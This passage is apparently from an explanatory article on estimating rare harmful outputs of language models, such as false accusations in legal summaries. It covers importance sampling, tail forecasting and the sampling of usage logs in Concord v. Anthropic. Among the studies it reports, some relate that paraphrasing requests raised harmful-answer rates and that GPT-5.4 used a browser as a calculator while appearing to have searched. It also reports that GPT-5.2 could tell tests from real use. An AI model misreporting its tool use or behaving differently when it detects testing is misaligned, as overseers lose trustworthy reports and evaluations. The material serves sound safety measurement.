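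h = Σ P(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)]

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, in which a harmful text counts as its weight, P(x)/Q(x), and a harmless one as zero. To estimate this average, the tester runs the altered model n times, adds up the weights of the harmful outputs and divides by n. The tester can calculate each weight exactly, because a text's probability under either model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. P(x) has to include the product's temperature and any filtering of unlikely tokens.

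The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average over many repetitions of the test. This holds only if the altered model can produce every harmful text that the original can. Any harmful text with a Q(x) of zero would never enter the sum.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the altered model produces harmful outputs in 20% of runs, and all harmful outputs have the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. The tester would expect 100 harmful outputs in 500 runs, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. Only the number of harmful outputs is uncertain, so the relative standard error is √(0.8 / (0.2 × 500)), or about 9%. Plain counting would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision, 2,500 times as many.

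### Why real gains are smaller

In practice the weights are unequal, because an alteration that raises the probability of a fabrication also changes the probabilities of other words. If g is the altered model's harm rate, the relative standard error becomes

√((c/g − 1) / n)

where c is the average squared weight of the harmful outputs divided by the square of their average weight. When all the weights are equal, c is 1. When they are unequal, the harmful outputs carry only as much information as a number c times smaller, their effective sample size. With four weights of 0.0005 and one of 0.05, for example, the five outputs have an effective sample size of about 1.1, because one of them supplies nearly the whole estimate.

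Small differences between the models add up over a long text. Suppose the two models' probabilities differ by about 10% at each of 300 tokens, in either direction at random. The logarithm of the weight is the sum of 300 small terms, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × √300, or 1.7. Weights five or six times larger or smaller than the median are then common, and c is about 20. The 100 harmful outputs in the example provide only as much information as 5, and the relative standard error rises from 9% to about 45%. Counting would need 50,000 runs to match that, so the saving in runs falls from a factor of 2,500 to 100.

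A more dangerous problem arises when the altered model seldom writes some of the harmful texts that the original writes. Suppose that half of the original's false accusations say that Marsh forged a certificate and half say that he bribed an inspector. The altered model writes the forgery accusation in 20% of runs and the bribery accusation in 1 run out of 100,000. Nearly every test of 500 runs would include the first accusation but not the second, and would give a rate of about 0.00005, half the true figure, with a relative standard error of only 9%. About 1 test in 200 would include a bribery accusation, which has a weight of 5, and would put the rate at about 0.01, a hundred times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly all of them are about half of it, and their small standard errors give the tester no sign of the mistake.

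Importance sampling does not reduce the effect of a judge's false flags either. In the worked example, a sound summary has a weight of about 1, so one false flag among the 500 runs would add about 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.0001. But with only about a hundred flags, people can recheck them all.

### Tests on five open models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the main study of importance sampling for harmful answers. The researchers first counted harmful answers to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. They put each request to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Each model gave one greedy answer per request, then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

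| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so it is not a harm rate. Over that many runs, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 50,000 could produce a figure like Olmo-3-7B's through its errors alone.

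Angell and colleagues then estimated the rate for each request from 1,000 runs of an altered model and compared it with the count from the 10,000 original runs. They used two techniques to keep the weights from varying too widely. One blends the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. The other uses the altered model only for the opening of an answer, and the original writes the rest. Every token the original writes has a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. To choose the settings, they tried many combinations on 10% of the requests and picked the one that brought the altered model closest to an ideal, which would write only harmful texts and in the same proportions as the original. They used the same altered model for every request.

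The two sets of estimates generally agreed. According to the paper, using the altered model takes 10 to 20 times fewer runs. For example, rates of around 1 in 10,000 can be estimated from 500 runs. Five hundred runs of the altered model also revealed more requests with a non-zero rate than 1,000 runs of the original.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest outputs, which are the reason for using the method. The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful answer in the 10,000 original runs, which is 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if it produced a harmful answer in those runs, and its measured rate is then at least ten times too high. The counts are imprecise even at higher rates. For a count of 10 in 10,000, a rate of 0.001, a footnote gives a 95% interval of 0.00048 to 0.0018 (the upper end is misprinted as 0.00018).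 For a count of 1 in 10,000, the exact interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so agreement with such a count is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

Other researchers got much poorer results when they reran the method. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs from one opening. They repeated the test 40 times, with 14,336 runs each time. The altered model produced toxic stories in 45% of runs, and only 11% of the tests estimated the rate as zero, whereas about 84% would have done so by counting. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, which is about three times the rate itself and larger than the 2.9 or so in 100,000 that counting would give with the same number of runs. A few very large weights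 can cause this much variation.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 runs. It underestimated the rate for disinformation requests by 31% and overestimated the rate for requests about illegal goods by 129%, with an effective sample size of 1 in the illegal-goods test. But their altered model gave harmful answers to the disinformation requests in only 2.3% of runs, compared with 2.6% for the original. An altered model that gives harmful answers no more often than the original can't reduce the number of runs needed, so the test may reflect the tuning of that model more than the method itself. Liu and colleagues were also comparing the method with a competing method of their own. Together, the two papers suggest that the reduction in runs depends heavily on the altered model, and that a tester should repeat the whole estimate several times to see how much the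 results vary.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

Angell and colleagues also measured hallucination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), which can occur without a harmful request. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 prompts designed to encourage each failure. One prompt asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. On one run Llama replied that it could find no reliable information, and on another it described the octopus as a real species from the Indo-Pacific. A larger model scored each answer for coherence and for the failure being tested, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50 out of 100.

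At every number of runs, importance sampling was at least as close as counting to the results of 10,000 original runs. Its advantage was bigger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these prompts.

This is the closest test so far to the lawsuit problem, but it used prompts chosen because they often cause errors. Angell and colleagues say that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing a hallucination, and that they lacked the computing power to check their method on such prompts. A false accusation in an otherwise accurate summary may also be harder to estimate. If a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses a request, the altered model can hand over early, which keeps the weights close together. A fabrication can start anywhere in a long summary, so the altered model would have to write more of the text, which would spread the weights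 further.

### The effect of rewording

The method needs fewer runs per request, so Angell and colleagues could use it to compare different wordings. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model being tested. Most paraphrases kept the original meaning, but the estimated rates often differed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated rate of 1.4 in 10 million for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 1.4 in 1,000 for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, about 10,000 times higher.

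The exact ratio is unreliable. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate, and nobody could check a rate of 1.4 in 10 million by counting. The researchers did run an ordinary test on 100 of the requests, with 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst paraphrase |
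|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the effect is real, at least for requests the models usually refuse. Nobody has yet run the same experiment on fabrications in ordinary summaries. If they behave similarly, the fabrication rate for "Summarise this case", say 1 in 10,000, would be a poor guide to the rate for "What did the architect do wrong?" The tester would have to measure the rate for the wordings users send. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst rate among unseen requests, a problem that concerns a whole deployment.

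### Who can use the method

The tester needs the model's weights (its internal parameters) to make the altered model. A developer has them, and so does anyone who uses an open model. Outside investigators and deployers who rent a model through an API usually do not. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might need only the token probabilities and the ability to start an answer for the model, but some services don't offer those either.

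Their experiments covered single questions and models that answer without reasoning at length first. They give formulas for extending the method to reasoning models and to conversations, but did not test them. For a reasoning model, the weight must include both the reasoning and the answer. With 3,000 tokens instead of 300 and the same 10% differences, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless, unless the altered model wrote only a small part of the text. For a conversation, the tester must multiply the ratios from every turn and also simulate the user's replies.

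### Other ways to estimate rare outputs

Several other methods estimate the rate for a fixed prompt without altering the model. One family, called splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. If an event requires four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has happened, its overall probability is 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, 1,000 runs per step would give a relative standard error of about 19%. Counting would need about 280,000 runs to be as precise.

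Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, works in a similar way. It pauses the original model at intervals, groups the partly written answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, and spends more runs on the riskier groups. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look risky. Each starts with a weight of 0.001, for a total of 0.01. The method copies them until there are 500, each with a weight of 0.00002, and thins out the other 990 to 500. Finally, it adds up the weights of the answers that turned out harmful. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it noisy. On the story prompt, the best grouping needed about half as many runs as counting, while grouping by the judge's score alone needed more than twice as many. The best versions used the model's internal activations, which again requires access to its parameters.

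Weighted ensemble sampling is more accurate than reusing an altered model's outputs when the definition of harm changes after a test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a text counted as harmful, which raised the true rate on another story prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Reusing the altered model's old outputs gave an estimate of only 12.1, because that model concentrated on texts that met the original definition. Weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates between 28.5 and 29.5 when its groups were based on internal activations. The same thing would happen if a tester decided after the test to count accusations of bribery as well as forgery.

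*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method cuts a finished text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that makes extreme texts more common by a known amount, then corrects for that amount. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, it estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than those samples could. Doubling the length of the procedure changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so those are probably right only to an order of magnitude. The basic version needs no access to the model's weights.

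Both methods need a score that rises gradually as a text gets closer to the harmful output. Readability can be scored this way, but a summary that says Marsh missed deadlines is no closer to an accusation of forgery than any other accurate summary. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a substitute score that changes more smoothly. For the lawsuit prompt, the tester could perhaps use the model's probability for "forged" and similar words at each point in the text, if the service reveals it.

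In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) build a tree of the most likely ways an answer could continue, rather than sampling answers. A judge labels the ends of the branches, and they add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones. Four open models gave no harmful greedy answers to 100 requests, yet their harmful branches had a combined probability of between 0.4% and 21%. The tree leaves out unlikely tokens, such as "forged", so it is unsuitable for very rare fabrications. Even if it kept 99% of the probability at each of 20 tokens, it could miss 18% of the total.

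Other methods vary the prompt instead of the output. Wu and Hilton (2024) first set out this problem formally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random strings of tokens to very small models at temperature zero and estimated how often a particular token would come next, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over the prompts did best, followed by extrapolating from the models' internal activations, and counting did worst. They also show that importance sampling must fail if a model scrambles its input with a secure hash function, because nobody could find an input that gave a chosen output, although the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

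Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found on the same models that importance sampling often missed the rarest tokens and returned a rate of zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate the rate. Their own method, which applies splitting to the model's internal activations, gave estimates that were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. The better method depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. A tester checking a safety limit would rather have an estimate that is too high than a zero.

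Searching for error-prone prompts can be very efficient when the failures follow a pattern. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* learns which versions of a question template a model tends to get wrong and concentrates its tests there. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. Counting failures would take about 100 million runs to reach that precision at the 0.01% rate.

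In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to prompts. Their method needed only the model's responses, so they could test commercial models. Using 3,700 runs, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to about 3 prompts in 10,000. For GPT-5.4 the rate was about 1.3%. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from a smaller model's vocabulary, not questions that people would ask. On open models, switching to a different smaller model changed the estimated rate by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as failure rates in actual use.

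## Forecasting harm across a whole deployment

So far, all 100,000 monthly requests have concerned one case. A real legal assistant would get questions about thousands of cases, in many wordings, and each prompt would have its own harm rate. The query distribution is the set of prompts that users send and how often they send each one.

The expected number of harmful outputs now depends on the mean harm rate across prompts, weighted by how often users send each one. If that mean is 1 in 2,000, the company should still expect 50 false accusations a month, however much the rates differ between prompts.

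For harm so serious that one instance is too many, the more useful figure is the chance of at least one. If the n requests have rates p₁ to pₙ and the runs are independent, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the aggregate risk. When all the rates are small, it is close to 1 − exp(−expected number). For the false accusations, it is practically 1. For a harm with a mean rate of 1 in a million, it is about 10% over a month of 100,000 requests and about 70% over a year, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

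### Spread-out and concentrated risk

Two deployments can have the same mean harm rate even if the harm is spread very differently across prompts. Suppose that in one version of the assistant, every prompt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a false accusation on each run. In another version, 999 prompts in 1,000 never produce one, and the remaining prompt does so in half of its runs, perhaps because the search tool finds a page about a namesake. Both versions produce about 50 false accusations per 100,000 requests.

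The company cannot tell from the number of accusations which version it has. If each request is drawn independently from the query distribution, its chance of harm is 1 in 2,000 under either version, so the monthly counts follow the same binomial distribution.

The difference appears when someone who received a false accusation runs the prompt again. In the spread-out version, 20 more runs have a 1% chance of repeating it, and it takes about 1,400 to reach an even chance. In the concentrated version, the complainant must have sent one of the bad prompts, so five more runs have a 97% chance of repeating it. In general, the chance that one rerun of a complainant's prompt repeats the harm is

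E[p²] / E[p]

where E means the average over the query distribution. This exceeds the mean rate whenever the rates differ, because prompts with high rates produce more of the complaints. Many deployments probably contain both kinds of risk. Some complainants could then reproduce the accusation in minutes and others practically never, so a company that fails to reproduce a complaint has not shown it to be false.

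The two versions also need different repairs. In the concentrated version, engineers can look for what the bad prompts have in common and correct it, for example by making the search tool check which Marsh a page describes. The spread-out version has no distinct set of bad prompts, so the company would have to change the model or its sampling settings, or check every summary against the court papers.

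Some repairs work for the spread-out version but only halve the harm in the concentrated one. Suppose the product writes each summary twice and removes any accusation that appears in only one of them. In the spread-out version, the accusation would survive about once in 4 million requests. In the concentrated version, both summaries would contain it in a quarter of the requests that use a bad prompt, so 25 users in every 100,000 would still receive it.

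### Splitting a test budget

A tester who wants to know the mean rate has to decide how many prompts to try and how often to run each one. Suppose the tester draws m prompts at random from the query distribution, runs each k times and averages the results. For a prompt with rate p, the share of harmful outputs in k runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The prompts also differ from one another, which adds the variance of p itself. For the average over m prompts, the variance is therefore

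Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

The second term depends only on mk, the total number of runs, so splitting the same budget differently does not change it. The first term shrinks only when the tester adds prompts. For a fixed number of runs, the tester therefore gets the best estimate of the mean by using a different prompt for each run. The table shows the effect for a budget of 100,000 runs.

| Prompts × runs each | Relative standard error, spread-out version | Relative standard error, concentrated version | Chance that the test includes a bad prompt (concentrated version) |
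|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 1 | 14% | 14% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 14% | 33% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 14% | 100% | 63% |
| 100 × 1,000 | 14% | 316% | 10% |

In the bottom row, nine in ten tests of the concentrated version would produce no accusations in 100,000 runs. From that result, a tester who assumed every run had the same chance of producing an accusation would calculate an upper bound of 0.003%, although the true mean is 0.05%.

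Single runs are not always the cheapest choice, because each new prompt can have a cost of its own. Someone may have to obtain and read the court papers before anyone can judge a summary. If preparing a prompt costs C and each run costs c, the most precise estimate for the money comes from setting k to about

√( (C/c) × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p) )

In the concentrated version, the last two quantities are almost equal. If preparing a case costs $5 and generating and judging a summary costs 5 cents, the best k is about 10.

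Identifying the worst prompts requires running each one repeatedly, as Broadwater and Broadwater found. An accusation in a single run could come from a prompt that fails half the time or from one that fails once in 2,000 runs.

A tester can combine the two approaches by running many prompts once, then rerunning those that produced an accusation. In either version of the assistant, running 100,000 prompts once each would produce about 50 accusations. Rerunning those 50 prompts ten times each takes only 500 more runs, and would produce about 250 more accusations in the concentrated version and probably none in the spread-out version. The first round would still miss about half of the bad prompts it included, since each has an even chance of passing a single run.

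### How wording changes the answer

Angell and colleagues found widely differing harm rates across paraphrases of harmful requests. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied factual questions. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where harmless changes of wording or layout alter a model's answers to individual questions but leave its overall accuracy about the same.

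The researchers tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples before the question, or had another model paraphrase the text. They counted the option with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. The table shows results for two of the models. Med-HALT contains medical questions, Wiki-FACTOR contains facts from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

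| Benchmark | Llama2-13B-Chat: accuracy | Llama2-13B-Chat: questions whose answer changed | Llama3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Llama3-8B-Instruct: questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-HALT | 34.8% | 60.5% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 50.3% | 47.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.0% | 21.8% | 39.3% | 17.1% |

Across the variants, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. On Med-HALT, the two models were almost equally accurate, but Llama2 changed its answer on about twice as many questions as the other model.

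These percentages overstate how often answers switch between right and wrong. A question counts as changed if any two variants led to different options, even if both were wrong, and trying more variants can only raise the figure. Ganesh and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered both correctly and consistently. They called answers consistent if two randomly chosen variants had at least an 80% chance of giving the same answer. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, accuracy was typically 25–30%, but models answered only 15–20% of questions both correctly and consistently. Somewhere between a fifth and a half of the correct answers therefore depended on the wording or layout.

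Retrieval, which a legal assistant would need, had mixed effects. When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to the prompts, the models answered more questions correctly and consistently. But some errors that had been consistent began to appear only with some wordings, because different paraphrases retrieved different documents.

The models are old and fairly small, and a chosen option is much easier to score than a written summary, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But tests of those products probably still need to sample different wordings as well as different cases.

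### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployment will usually include worse prompts than any in the test because it includes more prompts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, devised a five-step method for forecasting the highest harm rate among n deployment prompts from a much smaller set of m test prompts.

1. Draw the m test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and measure each one's harm rate p, which the paper calls its elicitation probability.
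2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A rate of 1 in 100,000 has a score of −2.44, 1 in 1,000 has −1.93, and 1 in 2 has 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with S, the share of prompts that score at least as high. With 1,000 test prompts, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
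5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast rate.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of S falls roughly in a straight line at the highest values. Jones and colleagues argue informally that these scores belong to that class, and otherwise rely on how well the line fits the data. The double logarithm also keeps the forecast rate below 1, however far the line extends.

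Suppose the line for 1,000 test prompts puts the tenth-highest rate at 1 in 100,000 and the highest at 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 5 to 3 between these points, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.6. The next two values are 1.8 and 1.08, which give the worst prompt a forecast rate of 1.6% among 10,000 prompts and 8.3% among 100,000, although no test prompt had a rate above 0.1%.

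The same line gives the share of prompts whose rate exceeds any threshold. The tester can also estimate the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment, drawing most rates from the measured ones and the highest from the line.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each subject. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

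The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the worst rate among 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For deployments of up to 500,000 requests, forecasts of the aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

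Most of these experiments used two substitutes for measuring how often a model gave harmful answers. One was the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, and the other was the probability of a key word in that sentence given the words before it. Neither needs repeated runs. For the lawsuit assistant, the equivalent would be the probability of "Marsh forged a safety certificate", which leaves out every other way of accusing him.

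A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 where failures were rare, and counted those that contained the key word. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But a few hundred runs are only enough to detect failures much more frequent than the lawsuit accusation. Another experiment used hidden instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine as prompts, and counted a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question as a failure. The forecast probability was off by an average of 0.05. None of the experiments concerned fabrication.

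For a rare fabrication, errors in the measured rates could make the forecast far too high. In the spread-out version of the assistant, every prompt has a rate of 0.05%. If a tester runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, about 48 prompts will produce one accusation by chance, and one will probably produce two. The ten highest measured rates will then be one of 2% and nine of 1%. A line through them forecasts a worst rate of about 8% among 100,000 prompts, more than 160 times the true figure. The tester can avoid this error by rerunning the highest-scoring prompts and using only the new results, or by measuring their rates with importance sampling.

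### Later tests of the forecast

Angell and colleagues criticised the reliance on one fixed sentence and made their own forecasts from importance-sampling estimates of actual harmful answers. They split 7,725 paraphrased requests at random, used 30% to predict the worst rate among the other 70%, and found close agreement. This was an easier problem because the deployment was only about twice the size of the test and, with 25 paraphrases of each request, almost every request in the deployment had another paraphrase of the same request in the test.

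Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine why the forecast fails. They separate its error into three parts:

- Random noise in the ten highest scores affects every model, and with ten points it makes the forecast too high on average. This fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.
- The true scores may follow a curve instead of a line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.
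- The deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

The concentrated version of the lawsuit assistant is an extreme example of how a test can miss a kind of prompt. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no bad prompt. Every measured rate would then be zero, and a line fitted to those rates could not predict a prompt that fails half the time.

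The researchers also tried the method on real messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven Qwen and Gemma models. At the worst size for each model, the true figure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

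The method was at its weakest in that comparison, which used 44 prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, and took each model's worst deployment size. But larger tests did not reliably correct the error. In a related experiment on one small model, with deployments always ten times the size of the test, the average forecast for offensive words was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Forecasts of other properties, such as answer length, were mostly too high. A tester therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

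Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast fits its behavior. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempt on the WildChat prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and did not damage normal answers.

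### Test prompts and real use

All these calculations assume that the test prompts resemble what users send. Safety tests often use difficult prompts because those reveal more failures. Suppose that "What did the architect do wrong?" produces a false accusation in 1 run out of 200, and "Summarise this case" in 1 out of 20,000. A test with equal numbers of each would give an estimate of about 250 false accusations per 100,000 requests. If only 5% of real requests are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the expected number is about 30.

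A tester who knows the real mix of prompts can correct for this by weighting each kind by its share of use, but weighting cannot account for kinds of prompt that the test left out. Jones and colleagues did not study such mismatches, but Schwarzer and Niekum did. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types. The typical forecast error rose from under two orders of magnitude to nearly four.

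Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared how well realistic and difficult prompts predicted misbehaviour in OpenAI's models after release. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next answer, and compared its rate of misbehaviour with the rate after its release. Where the real rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

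The simulated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low, was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it occurred in 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming its rates would match the previous model's, although they did better on the behaviours that had changed most.

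Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live product, not from the choice of prompts. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Artificial tests can also change the model's behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

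Developers can draw realistic prompts from their usage logs, but outside testers usually can't. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of recent OpenAI conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still good enough for a rough estimate. But WildChat consists of general conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it is probably less representative of what lawyers ask a specialised product.

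## Measuring the rate from usage logs

Usage logs are a provider's stored records of real prompts and outputs, so they avoid the mismatch between test prompts and real use. If the company kept every summary its assistant wrote last month, it could in principle read them all and count the false accusations. A popular service may have hundreds of millions of records, so investigators usually have to work from a sample.

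In Concord Music Group v. Anthropic, the parties disputed how large such a sample should be. Music publishers sued in October 2023, alleging that Anthropic's model Claude infringes their copyright by reproducing song lyrics. They wanted to know how typical such prompts and outputs were. The same statistics apply to any rare output, whether copied lyrics or fabrications.

The logs covered the six months from 22 September 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that searching all of them was impractical, and told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant sample" instead (*Order Resolving Discovery Disputes*, 2025). Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, points out in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025) that statisticians use "statistically significant" to describe the result of a test,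 not a sample. Chen took the court to mean a sample large enough to estimate how common lyric requests were.

### How many records to draw

Suppose a share p of all records contains a lyric request, and an investigator draws n records at random. The relative standard error is the same as for repeated runs, with p in place of the harm rate. Multiplying it by z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence, gives the relative margin of error:

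ε = z √((1 − p) / (p n))

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = z² (1 − p) / (p ε²)

Anthropic assumed a prevalence of 0.006%, or 6 lyric requests in every 100,000 records, and the publishers accepted that figure for the sake of argument. The table shows the formula's results at that prevalence.

| Relative margin | Records needed | Expected lyric requests | 95% range if the sample shows 0.006% |
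|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.02 million | about 60 | 0.0045% to 0.0075% |
| 11.3% | 5.0 million | about 300 | 0.0053% to 0.0067% |
| 5% | 25.6 million | about 1,500 | 0.0057% to 0.0063% |

Anthropic offered 1 million records, based on the 25% margin, and the publishers asked for 24.5 million, based on the 5% margin. The publishers' figure is slightly lower than the formula gives, perhaps because they corrected for the size of the dataset. A sample can be a little smaller when it covers a noticeable share of the whole dataset, and this correction would give 24.5 million for a dataset of roughly 570 million records. Chen mentions "hundreds of millions", and the court has kept the exact number under seal.

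For rare events, the relative margin is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of hits, so halving it takes four times as many records. The formula also requires the prevalence, which the sample is supposed to measure. Chen had no pilot sample and relied on a manual review of some records to estimate it. If the true prevalence were 0.001%, 5 million records would contain only about 50 lyric requests, and the margin would be 28% instead of 11.3%. The assumed prevalence is therefore useful only for planning. Once investigators have the sample, they should calculate the interval from the hits they find, using the exact method if there are few. For 60 hits, the exact interval runs from 24% below the estimate to 29% above it.

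### The arguments over size and randomness

In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers argued that a single assumed prevalence could not cover the many kinds of prompt and output they wanted to study. This is a good argument for a larger sample. If one kind of request made up a tenth of all lyric requests, Anthropic's sample would contain about 6 examples of it and the publishers' sample about 147.

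They also said that 1 million records were too few to capture isolated events, such as a search for their lyrics that they said Anthropic's founder had made. But a random sample is a poor way to find a particular record. If the dataset held 500 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only a 5% chance of including that search. Searching the founder's account would be easier and more reliable.

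Anthropic replied that extra records would add little precision for their cost. It also accused the publishers of inconsistency, because their complaint alleged that millions of records contained the word "lyric", but they now treated lyric requests as being as rare as lightning strikes. If lyric requests were common, a small sample would be enough. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 1 million records would contain about 1,000 lyric requests, giving a relative margin of error of 6%.

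Anthropic proposed a simple random sample, in which every record has the same chance of selection. The publishers had proposed taking records from a fixed set of days before and after they sued. Chen objected that use differs between weekdays and weekends, that Claude's user base was changing quickly, and that the publishers' own agents may have been testing Claude around the time of the lawsuit. Taking more records from the same days would not correct these problems. If the publishers had chosen the days at random, they would have had a cluster sample, which can give an unbiased estimate. But records from the same day tend to be similar, so each adds less information, as with runs from the same session.

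### The order for 5 million pairs

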